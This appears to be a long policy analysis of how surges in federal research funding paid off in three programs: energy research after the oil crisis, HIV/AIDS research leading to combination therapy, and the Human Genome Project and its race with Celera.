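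The demonstration plant, planned for the Clinch River in Tennessee, was supposed to cost about $400 million, with industry paying more than half. By 1982 the estimate was $3.6 billion, and GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) noted that this left out the plutonium for its fuel. Meanwhile, the reason for building the plant had disappeared, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast and there was more uranium than people had thought. Resources' *A Matter of Breeding* explains that breeders cost so much more to build than ordinary reactors that even pessimistic assumptions about uranium prices did not make them cheaper to use.

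President Carter tried to stop the Clinch River Breeder Reactor, calling it "premature, technically outmoded, and unnecessary" while it was costing $15 million a month, according to the American Presidency Project's *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement*. Congress kept it going, and in 1982 it survived a Senate vote by 49 to 48. The Senate refused more money in October 1983, by 56 to 40, according to *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* by the League of Conservation Voters, which had campaigned against the reactor. By then the project had used $1.66 billion and needed another $2.5 billion, according to GAO's *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983).

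### Why demonstration projects outlived their case

In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Cohen, Noll and colleagues studied six federal programs intended to produce commercial technology: the breeder reactor, synthetic fuels, solar cells, communications satellites, the space shuttle and a supersonic airliner. Only the satellites were worth their cost, though Linda Cohen also counted solar cells as a technical success. In an interview with Anne Michaud (*Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*), she said the other four were failures because they carried on as before after early results showed that the technology probably would not work, not because they lost money.

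They argue that large projects attract more political support because they benefit more people. A small research project employs a few scientists, while a demonstration plant brings construction jobs and contracts. The Clinch River contracts were spread across the country, so many members of Congress had a reason to protect them. Scientists and officials can see that small projects are easy to cancel, which encourages them to propose large ones. Congress also usually trades off programs within a single agency's budget, so a plant that runs over budget takes money from the agency's other research. Cohen said the breeder should have gone back to small-scale research by about 1975. Instead, the government spent eight more years on the plant and cut the research that might have led to a better design.

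As insurance against a uranium shortage, Clinch River made sense only if it cost less than the likely loss. The much larger breeder that France was building at the time, which supporters could also cite, closed in the late 1990s after years of technical trouble. The Energy Department's program in magnetohydrodynamics, a way of generating electricity by passing hot gas through a magnetic field, fits the same pattern. The department spent over $1 billion on it, and industry paid less than 10 percent of the cost. The department tried to end the program, but Congress kept funding it until 1993.

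### What the 2001 review found

A National Research Council committee examined 39 programs in energy efficiency and fossil fuels from 1978 to 2000. Nuclear and renewable energy were outside its remit. The committee sorted benefits into economic, environmental and security gains. It also distinguished between benefits already achieved, technologies that were ready but not yet worth using, and knowledge that might be useful later.

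To estimate the economic benefits of the efficiency technologies, the committee assumed that each would have reached the market five years later without the government. It therefore counted only $8 billion of the $37 billion saved by low-emissivity glass, which has a thin coating that keeps heat from escaping through windows.

The committee estimated that $13 billion of public spending produced about $40 billion in benefits. The rows below are in 1999 dollars and use the committee's detailed budgets, which add up to slightly less than $13 billion.

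| Programs | Public cost | Estimated economic benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient refrigerator compressors | $1.6 million | $7 billion |
| Electronic ballasts for fluorescent lights | $6 million | $15 billion |
| Low-emissivity glass | $4 million | $8 billion |
| Other 14 efficiency programs | $1.6 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Fossil fuel programs, 1978–1985 | $6.0 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Fossil fuel programs, 1986–2000 | $4.5 billion | $7.4 billion |

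Three projects costing less than $12 million produced nearly three-quarters of the benefit. The others together returned about $11 billion, less than they cost. The portfolio's average return is therefore a very poor guide to what another billion dollars would have achieved.

The five-year assumption is a guess, but the result for the three cheap projects barely depends on it. If the government had brought them forward by only six months, the benefit would still have been roughly $3 billion. It's harder to say how much of that benefit was due to research. Manufacturers did part of the work, and state and federal efficiency standards then ensured that the products spread. Average electricity use per refrigerator quadrupled between 1947 and 1974, then fell by more than two-thirds as researchers, utilities and regulators all worked to reduce it. The market was also likely to neglect these improvements,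 since builders and landlords had little reason to pay for efficiency when tenants usually paid the energy bills.

The fossil fuel programs of the surge years did worst. Between 1978 and 1981, commercial-size plants for making liquid fuel and gas took up about half the money spent on coal conversion over the whole period. In the rush, managers skipped the stage between laboratory equipment and full-scale demonstrations. The committee concluded that "forced government introduction of new technologies" had not worked. Cohen was a member of the committee, so its conclusion is not fully independent support for her argument.

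The figures leave out environmental benefits, which the committee valued at $60 billion to $90 billion. Most of these benefits came from controlling nitrogen oxide pollution from power plants, and the total depends heavily on the assumed damage per ton.

### Shale gas and solar cells

The committee finished its work just before the rapid growth of shale gas, one of the best-known results of energy research. Shale gas is natural gas held in dense rock, and drillers release it by pumping in fluid at high pressure. It provided 1.6 percent of American gas in 2000 and 23 percent in 2010.

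The Energy Department spent $137 million, in 1999 dollars, on research into eastern shales between 1978 and 1992, about two-thirds of it in the first few years. The review credited this program with half of the extra shale gas from the Appalachian region and 10 percent of the extra output from fields in Michigan and Texas. Those shares cover only the modest growth before 2000, and nobody has a comparable figure for the later shale boom.

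Wang and Krupnick credit the shale boom mainly to Mitchell Energy, a Texas company that spent about $250 million on one shale field between 1981 and 1997, at a loss. The federal program had not included that field. The company copied a foam-based method from the eastern program but soon dropped it, and made its breakthrough by using mostly water. The oil industry had developed horizontal drilling largely on its own. Government research was critical, however, to microseismic mapping, which locates underground cracks by detecting the vibrations they make as they form. In the Breakthrough Institute's *New Investigation Finds Decades of Government Funding Behind Shale Revolution*, Dan Steward, a former Mitchell geologist, credited the Department of Energy with beginning the work that others then carried forward.

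Skeptics reply that federal price controls had helped cause the gas shortage, so federal policy as a whole may have delayed the technology. Public research probably sped up shale gas development, but high gas prices and Mitchell's persistence were at least as important. Wang and Krupnick decline to divide the credit among these causes.

Solar cells took even longer. From 1975 the government funded a program that bought panels in batches and set tougher durability tests for each new batch. Engineers could regularly measure their progress, at a small fraction of the cost of a synthetic fuel plant. Panel prices fell by about 97 percent between 1980 and 2012. In 2018 Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attributed about 60 percent of the decline to policies that expanded the market, many of them in Japan and Germany. That leaves about 40 percent for public research and all other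 causes combined.

### Whether more money would have helped

The economist David Popp found in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) that a 10 percent rise in energy prices eventually leads to about 3.5 percent more energy patents, with more than half of the effect arriving within five years. By this estimate, a doubling of prices would produce about 28 percent more patents without any new public money, so some of the inventions during the surge would have been made anyway.

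Popp's *They Don't Invent Them Like They Used To* (2006) used citations from later patents to measure how useful an invention was to other inventors. Citations per patent fell as a field aged. They also fell in years when inventors filed more patents in the same field, as would be expected if a surge brought diminishing returns. Government patents from before 1981, when public research was more applied, drew no more citations than private ones. Later government patents drew more, and private patents that built on them were 30 percent more likely to receive citations. The shift toward basic research may not fully explain this change, because a 1980 law had also made publicly funded inventions easier to license.

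Energy research may also take money and people away from other work. Popp and Richard Newell found in 2012 that extra energy research did not draw money from other industries. Within firms, however, more patents on alternative energy meant fewer patents of other kinds, often on finding and refining oil. Judging by citations, the lost patents were less useful to later inventors than the alternative energy patents, so society may have benefited from the exchange.

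Gregory Nemet and Daniel Kammen argued in 2007 that the United States could increase energy research five- to tenfold. They compared this with earlier programs, including Apollo and the Manhattan Project, and found no sign that large federal programs had reduced private research. This is good evidence that the country could afford the increase, but it is of little use for estimating the return on the last dollar spent. Popp's results suggest that this return would be much lower than the return on the first dollar.

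The most careful estimate of marginal returns comes from Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan's 2022 study of Energy Department grants to small firms. Some states add their own money when a local firm wins a federal grant, so similar firms received different amounts for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas. For every patent that the extra money produced at the recipients, other inventors produced three more, many in quite different technologies, so an evaluation of the recipients alone would miss most of the inventions. But these were small grants for early-stage work, and the result can't be applied to a plant costing billions.

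### The damage from the surge and from the collapse

Most of the waste on synthetic fuels and the breeder reactor came from how the government ran the surge, but steadier funding would not have made either one competitive with cheap oil and plentiful uranium. The review committee estimated that making liquid fuel directly from coal would be competitive only if oil stayed above $45 a barrel, and possibly far higher, but the price fell below $15 in 1986. Ending these programs sooner would have saved more money.

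The funding collapse did harm because the cuts also hit cheap, productive research. The budget for efficiency research did not return to its 1980 level in real terms until the late 1990s, even though this research included the three best investments in the review. American firms made most of the world's solar cells around 1980, but they lost their lead to Japan after the cuts. Nemet and Kammen found that patenting in wind and solar power rose and fell with research funding. Falling oil prices would have discouraged inventors anyway, so the budget cuts can't account for the whole decline. Nobody can measure the value of projects that never started, but given how much a few small ones returned, the loss could easily have exceeded the few billion dollars wasted on large plants.

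Energy researchers still risk losing their funding suddenly. In 2025 the Energy Department canceled billions of dollars in awards. Congress responded in its 2026 spending bill by forbidding the department to end an award merely because the agency's priorities had changed, according to the EFI Foundation. Congress can still cut the budget for new awards, as it did in the early 1980s.

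## HIV/AIDS research and the arrival of combination therapy

In 1981 American doctors began reporting a new condition, later named AIDS, in which the immune system fails and patients die of infections and cancers that healthy people usually resist. In the 1980s patients lived about a year, on average, after diagnosis. In 1996 doctors began combining three drugs against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. People who start modern combinations early can now expect a nearly normal lifespan. Spending on AIDS research rose faster than spending on energy research had after the oil crisis, and the growth lasted about 20 years. The surge also paid for a vaccine search, which has not succeeded.

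### From $21.7 million to a tenth of the NIH budget

Federal budgets were tight when AIDS appeared, and the NIH at first had to divert money from other research. It spent $21.7 million on AIDS in fiscal 1983, including about $9 million from Congress's first appropriation for AIDS. Fast growth began in 1986, when Congress started setting aside AIDS money in the regular budget. Spending then rose by 81 to 111 percent a year through 1988 and by about 25 percent in each of the next two years, reaching $740.5 million, or 9.8 percent of the NIH budget, in 1990. These figures come from an independent review, the Institute of Medicine's *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (1991). Spending in 1990 was 34 times its 1983 level, or about 26 times after inflation.

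From the early 1990s until 2014, Congress told the NIH to spend 10 percent of its budget on HIV, according to *Lifting All Boats*, a paper by amfAR, a charity that campaigns for HIV research. Total HIV funding peaked in 2004 at $3.69 billion in 2017 dollars.

The surge probably took little money from other diseases. NIH officials and congressional staff told the Institute of Medicine's committee that Congress had considered the AIDS budget separately until 1989, so the money would probably not have gone to other medical research. But other fields lost some researchers. The NIH defined AIDS research narrowly so that established scientists would have to change subjects to get the new money.

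### Why waiting for proposals was too slow

The NIH normally waits for scientists to send proposals, and peer review then takes about nine months. In 1981 nobody specialized in AIDS, so there were few proposals to review. The National Cancer Institute (NCI) held a conference on the disease that September, issued a call for proposals 11 months later, and made its first awards in March 1983.

Under pressure from Congress and the public, the NIH turned to faster methods. In 1986 it spent 53 percent of its AIDS budget on contracts, compared with about 6 percent of the rest of its budget. It invited proposals on subjects that its staff had chosen. It also set up large programs that its staff helped to direct, including the AIDS Clinical Trials Group (a network of research hospitals founded in 1987) and joint teams from universities and drug companies.

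At first the NIH funded some AIDS applications that peer reviewers had scored relatively poorly. Unsolicited applications to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which received more than half of the AIDS money, rose from 150 in 1987 to more than 400 in 1988, and by 1989 AIDS applications scored as well as others. The NIH then moved back toward ordinary grants, and by 1990 contracts had fallen to about a quarter of the AIDS budget. The cancer virus program of the 1970s had kept using contracts for much longer and lost the support of many biologists.

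In 1991, the NIH still had good AIDS projects left to fund. Reviewers rated about 37 percent of AIDS applications excellent or outstanding, but the NIH could afford to fund only about 25 percent of approved applications. Review scores are an imperfect guide to results, but these suggest that a somewhat larger budget would have funded research of similar quality. The committee warned, however, that some long-term studies of large groups of people might be reaching "a point of diminishing scientific return".

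### From AZT to three drugs

French scientists isolated HIV in 1983, and in 1984 Robert Gallo's laboratory at NCI published strong evidence that it caused AIDS. HIV is a retrovirus, so it copies its genes into DNA with an enzyme called reverse transcriptase. Scientists had known about this enzyme since 1970, and it was an obvious target for a drug.

AZT, the first drug to block it, already existed. Scientists with NCI funding had made it in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment and shelved it when it didn't work. According to *When to start antiretroviral treatment*, 1 of 145 AIDS patients who took AZT in the first trial died within 24 weeks, compared with 19 of 137 who took a placebo. American regulators approved AZT in March 1987, only three years after Gallo's papers.

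The AZT trial was too short to show that the drug's benefit would fade as the virus became resistant. Three more drugs reached patients by 1994, but they all blocked the same enzyme as AZT. Researchers then tried pairs of drugs. ACTG 175, a trial of 2,467 people reported in 1995, measured how many died, developed AIDS or lost half of their CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks. At least one of these happened to 32 percent of those on AZT alone and to about 20 percent of those who took it with a second drug. But another trial found no significant benefit from two drugs in sicker patients, most of whom had already taken AZT.

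The next advance was a drug against a different enzyme, protease, which cuts the virus's proteins into working parts. Regulators approved the first protease inhibitor, saquinavir, in December 1995 and two more in early 1996. In the ACTG 320 trial, 1,156 people who had already taken AZT received either two drugs or the same two plus a protease inhibitor. Over about nine months, 11 percent of the two-drug group developed AIDS or died, compared with 6 percent of the three-drug group.

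The American death rate from HIV fell by 47 percent between 1996 and 1997, according to the National Center for Health Statistics. Deaths fell from about 43,000 in 1995 to about 16,500 in 1997. New infections had peaked in the 1980s and doctors had become better at preventing pneumonia, but neither could explain such a sudden drop. Most people with HIV lived in Africa, where few could afford combination therapy until years later.

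### Why resistance defeats one drug but not three

HIV copies itself quickly and makes many mistakes. In most untreated patients, 10 million to 100 million cells are infected at any time, and half of them die within a day or two, according to *HIV drug resistance in HIV positive individuals under antiretroviral treatment*. The virus must therefore infect roughly 10 million new cells a day (N). Its copying enzyme makes about one error in every 2,000 to 5,000 genetic letters. Each letter can change into any of three others, so a particular change occurs in about one copy in 10,000 (μ = 0.0001).

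Suppose that each drug fails against a virus with one particular change, and that each drug requires a different change. The number of viruses that appear each day with resistance to all of k drugs is then about

N × μ^k

| Drugs | Fully resistant viruses |
|---|---|
| One | 1,000 a day |
| Two | one every 10 days |
| Three | one every 270 years |

The error rate estimated in living cells is about ten times lower, which would make the differences between the rows even larger. The model is crude, because resistance to some drugs requires several changes and one change can make the virus resistant to two similar drugs. It also doesn't account for how a strong combination reduces the number of cells the virus infects, which leaves fewer chances for new errors.

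The calculation applies only if the patient starts all the drugs together. If doctors add them one at a time, the virus has to overcome only one new drug at each step. This probably explains why two drugs did so little for patients who had already taken AZT. ACTG 320 showed that people changing treatment did better with at least two new drugs than with one. By the time triple therapy arrived, most patients who had taken weaker treatments already carried resistant virus, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of Antiretroviral Therapy for Multidrug-Resistant HIV*. Releasing each drug as soon as it was ready therefore made later treatment harder, although some of those patients would otherwise have died before triple therapy arrived.

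### Results in six months instead of years

The first AZT trial could use deaths to measure the drug's effect because its patients were so ill. In people with HIV who still feel well, AIDS usually takes years to develop, so a trial that measures progression to AIDS also takes years. Researchers therefore looked for a laboratory measurement that could stand in for illness and death.

The first measure used was the CD4 count, the number of CD4 cells in a cubic millimeter of blood, which falls as the disease advances. It proved unreliable on its own. The Concorde trial in Britain, Ireland and France gave 1,749 people without symptoms AZT either immediately or only once they became ill. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts, and the difference between the groups lasted, but after three years the early treatment had not reduced AIDS or deaths. An earlier American trial had found that AZT delayed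 AIDS in people without symptoms, but Concorde followed its patients for longer, and its results suggest that the delay was temporary.

Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, was a better guide. In 1996 John Mellors and colleagues tested stored blood from 180 men who had joined a long-running NIH study in the 1980s. Within five years, 8 percent of the quarter with the lowest viral loads had developed AIDS, compared with 62 percent of the quarter with the highest. The value of such a large, long-term study is hard to judge while it is running. The 1991 committee did not single it out for closure, but a funder looking only for quick results might have ended it before anyone had a good test for viral load.

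Trials that used viral load as the measure of success took about six months, according to NIAID's *Antiretroviral Drug Discovery and Development*, so companies could compare combinations quickly and drop the weak ones. ACTG 320 then confirmed that the three-drug combination, which greatly reduced viral load, also prevented illness and death. Viral load gave AIDS researchers a measure that cancer researchers lacked, but it came more than a decade into the epidemic and depended on technology for detecting tiny amounts of genetic material.

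### Who deserves the credit

AIDS research moved quickly in its first few years in large part because of earlier research on retroviruses. The Institute of Medicine's committee thought it would have been impossible to identify the virus and find treatments so soon without that research, including work paid for by the War on Cancer. NCI also found AZT's effect on HIV using methods developed for screening cancer drugs. Little of this progress can be credited to the surge in AIDS funding, because the virus was known and AZT was already in its first trial before the fastest budget growth began.

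Companies did most of the work of turning compounds into medicines. Burroughs Wellcome supplied AZT and paid for its first trial, and in 1994 an American appeals court upheld five of its six patents against a claim that NIH scientists were co-inventors. Roche, Abbott and Merck developed the first three protease inhibitors. Drug companies already knew how to block renin, a blood-pressure enzyme similar to HIV's protease. The NIH supported basic research and gave Abbott a grant of about $3.5 million, but these firms would probably have pursued such a large market anyway. Public money mattered more for the trials that showed how to combine drugs from competing companies, and for the long studies that showed what viral load meant.

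Activists changed how the research was run. ACT UP formed in New York in March 1987, too late to affect the approval of AZT. It demonstrated at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1988 and at the NIH in 1990, and its members learned enough science to win seats on the trial network's committees. They helped persuade officials to give experimental drugs to patients who couldn't join trials, and to approve drugs provisionally based on laboratory measurements. The sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996) how some of them later changed their minds about fast approval. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, an offshoot of ACT UP, asked the FDA not to approve saquinavir early without a much larger trial, and other activists objected. The activists' influence on access and trial design is well documented, but their effect on the budget is harder to separate from the effect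 of public fear of the epidemic.

The surge looks worthwhile even if it sped up triple therapy by only one year. About 27,000 fewer Americans died of HIV in 1997 than in 1995, and the NIH had spent roughly $9 billion on AIDS research by 1996. Speeding up the therapy by a year would have cost about $330,000 per American death postponed, far less than the several million dollars that federal agencies consider reasonable for preventing a death. This is the average return, and each additional dollar probably returned less.

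AIDS research also advanced immunology and virology, though advocates sometimes overstate how much. The O'Neill Institute (2025), a health policy center at Georgetown University, describes HIV research as critical to PD-1 inhibitors, an important class of cancer drugs. HIV researchers helped explain how PD-1 weakens immune cells, but Japanese scientists had discovered PD-1 in 1992 in unrelated work and had shown by 2002 that blocking its pathway slowed tumors in mice.

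### Did research follow the money?

*A 35-Year Review of Pre-Clinical HIV Therapeutics Research Reported by NIH ChemDB* (Jackson, Sumner et al., 2020) compared NIH funding for HIV treatments with four annual measures of laboratory research: compounds tested, drug targets studied, publications and patents, and mentions of targets in those documents. All four rose and fell with funding but did not respond significantly to new drug approvals. The paper concluded that funding and newly discovered targets influenced the amount of research more than approvals did.

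The timing fits this conclusion only partly. Three of the four measures peaked in 1998, five years before funding for treatments peaked at $967 million in 2017 prices. Those three had fallen by about a third by 2002 and recovered a little between 2003 and 2005. The fourth, the number of compounds, peaked in 2005. If money had been the main limit on research throughout, activity should not have fallen so far while the budget was still near its peak.

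Correlations like these can't show that funding caused the research. A growing epidemic or a promising discovery could have raised both, and any two series that rise for a decade and later decline tend to be correlated. The data include patents from companies but not their spending, and they measure research activity rather than medical benefit. Researchers tested about 100,000 compounds over the 35 years, but American regulators had approved only 55 drugs by 2018, and 11 of those were combinations of existing drugs.

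The 55 drugs act on only seven of the 204 targets that researchers had identified. The average time from identifying a target to approving its first drug was under 10 years for targets whose first drug arrived by 2003, and 21 years for targets whose first drug came later. These averages are weak evidence of diminishing returns because each covers only three targets. All six were also identified by 1996, so any first drug that arrived late was bound to have taken a long time.

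### The vaccine that did not arrive

In April 1984, the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The first large vaccine trials did not produce results until 2003.

| Trial | Year of result | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDSVAX, mainly North America | 2003 | 5,400 | No protection |
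| Step, mainly the Americas | 2007 | 3,000 | No protection, and more infections in some vaccinated men |
| RV144, Thailand | 2009 | 16,400 | 31 percent fewer infections |
| HVTN 702, South Africa | 2020 | 5,400 | 129 infections with the vaccine, 123 with placebo |
| Imbokodo, southern Africa | 2021 | 2,600 | 25 percent fewer infections, which could be chance |
| Mosaico, the Americas and Europe | 2023 | 3,900 | No protection |

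The vaccine's success in Thailand was too modest to justify using it, and HVTN 702, a trial of an adapted version, did not reproduce that success.

The Institute of Medicine's committee had listed the main obstacles to an HIV vaccine in 1991. The virus varies greatly, no animal model was adequate, and nobody knew which immune response would protect people. Some NIH officials wanted a centrally directed program that would bring the leading researchers together. The committee rejected the idea because it thought such a program would make sense only when experts agreed that a few well-defined questions remained. It was hopeful, though, about recent experiments in which killed virus had protected monkeys from a relative of HIV. Later that year British researchers found that they could protect some monkeys by injecting only the human cells used to grow the virus, so the earlier results had little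 to do with immunity to the virus.

Treatment and vaccine research dealt with the same virus and shared many institutions, but treatment research achieved more. One reason is that drug developers could see within months whether a treatment lowered viral load. Vaccine developers had no comparable measure, so they had to vaccinate thousands of people and wait for some to become infected. Vaccines also received only about a tenth of the NIH's AIDS money in 1990, compared with about 40 percent for treatments, and were harder to develop because the immune system almost never clears HIV without help. The HIV vaccine trial network did prove useful in 2020, when it switched to testing COVID-19 vaccines.

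### Lenacapavir and the budget since 2025

Lenacapavir, a drug made by Gilead, now does part of what people had hoped a vaccine would do. It blocks the protein shell around the virus's genes, which scientists identified as a target in 1988. One round of injections protects for six months, but unlike with most vaccines, the protection ends soon after the injections stop. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda whose results were reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women who received lenacapavir became infected, compared with 16 of 1,068 given a standard daily pill. American regulators approved it for prevention in June 2025, and the first generic supplies reached Zambia in November 2026, according to Brunet (2026), in *Global Health Watch*.

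The NIH's HIV budget was $3.29 billion in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, about a third below its 2004 peak after inflation. For 2027, the Trump administration has asked Congress to cut it by 18.3 percent, to $2.69 billion. The proposal from the NIH's Office of AIDS Research would raise spending on getting existing treatments to more people from $258 million to $460 million, while cutting the development and testing of new ones from $1.42 billion to $884 million. An NIH plan for the years to 2030, released in October 2026, makes the same shift. *New US HIV research plan* (Collins, 2026) reports that, according to the plan's own data, 43 percent of Americans with HIV do not have the virus under control. Better delivery could help many of them with existing drugs, so additional money may well do more good there in the short run, but spending on delivery will not produce a cure or replacements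 for drugs that stop working.

In the fall of 2026 the NIH also told its four HIV trial networks to pause new studies that they could not finish before their funding expires in November 2027. The networks receive more than $300 million a year, according to Positively Aware's *HIV advocates sound alarm as NIH hits ‘pause’*. On November 20, after months of delay, NIAID invited applications for the next seven years of funding. The Treatment Action Group's *TAG Scores a Big Win in Our Fight to Save AIDS Research* (2026) credits the invitation to two years of lobbying by activists, researchers and congressional staff. Applications are due in March 2027, which leaves less than nine months to review them and make awards before the current funding ends.

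## The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project had a much clearer goal than the search for an HIV vaccine. DNA is a long chain made from four kinds of chemical units, or bases, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A human genome contains about three billion of these letters, and the project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, aimed to list them in order. Laboratories could already read short stretches of DNA, so people mostly argued about the cost and whether the list was worth having.

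### Maps and machines first

In *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy planned to spend about $200 million a year for 15 years. The Energy Department was involved because it had long studied how radiation damages genes. Reading one letter of DNA then cost $2 to $5, including salaries and checking, so reading all three billion letters of the human genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion. The agencies decided not to begin large-scale sequencing until the price fell below 50 cents a letter, which would bring the total below $1.5 billion. In the first five years, they aimed to read only 10 million letters of human DNA, about 0.3 percent of the genome.

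Most of the early money therefore went to better sequencing machines, the smaller genomes of organisms such as yeast, and maps. A machine could read only a few hundred letters at a time, so researchers had to break DNA into fragments, read each one and join them by matching the overlapping ends. Because about half the genome consists of repeated passages, many fragments seemed to fit in several places. Maps helped researchers place them by giving the positions of short, unique sequences, and the plan called for one of these landmarks every 100,000 letters. Geneticists could also use the maps to search for disease genes long before the sequence was ready.

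Waiting was worthwhile, because by the end of the project a finished letter cost less than 9 cents. Managers could follow this price from year to year, and they allowed no more than one error in 10,000 letters. They needed both numbers because a laboratory can always cut costs by checking its work less carefully. The error limit let them compare very different methods by price. The NIH tested several sequencing centers in pilot projects from 1996, then in 1999 concentrated its money on three that could work accurately at a large scale.

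Federal spending rose from $28 million in 1988 to $135 million in 1991 and $437 million in 2003, according to the Department of Energy's *Budget*. The total was $3.8 billion. Adjusted for the rising cost of research, that is about $3.1 billion in 1991 prices, close to the original estimate. Sequencing human DNA took only a small part of the budget, although people often quote $3 billion as the price of the first human genome.

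### The fear of a drain on biology

Many biologists thought most of the letters in the genome were not useful, and neither the cost per letter nor the error rate measured usefulness. In 1990 Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, circulated a letter calling the project "mediocre science, terrible science policy." According to Utz's *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*, 55 people at 33 institutions then wrote to the NIH to oppose the project. All objected to the cost, and several called 95 percent of the genome "junk" because it contains no instructions for making proteins.

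Altmann (1990), a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted the money to go to training and university research instead. In another letter, a technician in San Diego warned that the project would deprive at least 1,000 scientists a year of their individual grants. This estimate was about right for a budget of $200 million, since the average NIH research grant was about $204,000.

The letter writers had reason to worry, because the number of new and renewed NIH project grants fell from 6,213 in 1988 to an estimated 4,633 in 1990. But the NIH's genome budget in 1990 was only $59.5 million, enough for about 290 average grants, so it could explain less than a fifth of the fall. Grants had also become longer and larger, which left less money for new ones. It's unclear whether Congress would have given the genome money to ordinary grants.

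The objection about junk DNA has held up less well. Some DNA that doesn't code for proteins controls when genes switch on and off, although the function of much noncoding DNA remains unknown. Janet Stavnezer, who had written in her letter that most of the genome was junk, later described the project as important and wonderful.

### The race with Celera

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the leading maker of sequencing machines announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome within three years. Venter expected this to cost $200 million to $250 million. He planned to skip mapping the genome and use a method called whole-genome shotgun sequencing, in which researchers break the entire genome into random fragments, read them and have a computer put them together. The public project also used random fragments, but it first divided the genome into mapped pieces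 of roughly 150,000 letters, so its computers could assemble each piece separately instead of the whole genome at once.

Random fragments miss some of the genome by chance. If the fragments together contain c times as many letters as the genome, the share that no fragment covers is about

e^(−c)

With c = 3, this is 5 percent, or 150 million letters. With c = 10, it is 0.005 percent, or about 140,000 letters. In April 2000, The Washington Times (2000) reported a complaint that Celera had checked its data three times instead of the promised ten, apparently a reference to c. Celera replied that its technology had worked better than expected. Celera could also fill gaps with data that the public project posted online every day. The genome Celera published in 2001 combined those data with its own. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera could not have assembled it without the public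 data, but Celera's scientists disagreed.

The public project responded quickly to Celera's challenge. In *New goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1998), Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project, and his colleagues moved the finishing date from 2005 to 2003. They also promised a "working draft" by the end of 2001, a date they soon brought forward too. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000 and published them the following February. Celera then stopped sequencing the genome, while the public project kept correcting errors and closing gaps until April 2003.

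The finished sequence still lacked about 8 percent of the genome, mostly highly repetitive DNA such as that around the centromeres, the narrow points where the two halves of a copied chromosome join. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003*, a comment on the 1998 plan, had warned that "complete" would mean only the DNA that existing methods could copy and read. Scientists later sequenced the missing parts with machines that read many thousands of letters at a time, and published them in 2022. They completed the Y chromosome a year later.

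### Money or competition?

Extra federal money doesn't explain why the public project sped up after 1998, since its US budget rose only 4 percent in 1999 and 14 percent in 2000. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, more than doubled its commitment to the main British sequencing center within days of Venter's announcement, but it did so in response to Celera.

Competition changed how managers used the money. According to a history by the IBM Center for The Business of Government, Collins had already seen that the project was falling behind, but he reorganized it only after Celera's challenge. Releasing a draft mattered most to other scientists, who could use most of the sequence about three years before the final version.

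Both sides also bought new, more automated sequencing machines from Celera's parent company. The public project would probably have bought them without the rivalry, so competition doesn't explain all of the increase in speed. It probably brought the finished sequence forward by one or two years, and a usable draft by somewhat more.

The time saved by the original surge is harder to estimate. Celera's budget is a poor guide to what the genome would have cost without public funding, because the company relied on public data and years of earlier public research. But sequencing was getting cheaper, and several companies were already collecting human genes in private databases. Without the project, scientists would probably have had most of the medically interesting genes by the early 2000s, many of them in databases that charged for access, and waited several more years for a complete public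 sequence.

### The fall in sequencing costs

The price of sequencing fell most after the project ended. The table uses estimates from the National Human Genome Research Institute, the part of the NIH that ran the project, as reported by DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* and other sources.

| Date | Cost of sequencing one human genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million |
| October 2007 | $7 million |
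| January 2010 | $47,000 |
| July 2014 | $4,905 |
| 2022 | about $500 |

The institute's series ends in 2022. Some manufacturers have since advertised genome sequencing for $100 or less, but such prices usually exclude the costs of staff and analysis.

The price of sequencing a human genome fell 13-fold in the six years to 2007, then about 150-fold in just over two years, as laboratories switched to machines that read millions of fragments at once. In 2004 the NIH began a program to cut the price to $1,000, and over the next decade it gave more than $200 million to companies and universities working on new methods. Solexa, a company founded by two Cambridge chemists and backed by private investors, developed the method that came to dominate, so American public funding deserves only part of the credit.

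The Human Genome Project still made the new machines far more useful. They read DNA in even shorter fragments than the machines of the 1990s, and assembling a genome from those fragments alone was very difficult. With a finished human sequence for comparison, researchers could look up where each fragment belonged.

### What open data added

From 1996 the public project required its laboratories to post new sequence within 24 hours, under an agreement known as the Bermuda rules. Celera charged drug companies $5 million to $15 million a year for its data. Academic scientists could use the data free for noncommercial research, but anyone developing a product had to negotiate a license. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it again, in 2002 or 2003.

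*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) used this arrangement to test whether restricting data holds back later research. Of the 27,882 genes in the study, 1,682 were at first available only from Celera. By 2009 those genes averaged 1.2 papers each on their links to diseases and other traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

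The public laboratories had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, so Celera's genes may have been less interesting. To account for this, Williams also followed each gene over time and found that the number of papers rose as soon as Celera's restrictions ended. Williams then compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into. The later group soon attracted as many papers per year as the earlier one, but knowledge of what its genes do stayed about a year behind. Overall, Williams estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

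This is strong evidence that open data raised the project's return, though the figure may overstate the loss to science as a whole, because scientists who avoided Celera genes may have studied other genes instead. In 2019 Bhaven Sampat and Williams found that patents on human genes had little or no effect on later research. A patent application has to disclose the sequence, so access to the data may have mattered more than who owned the rights.

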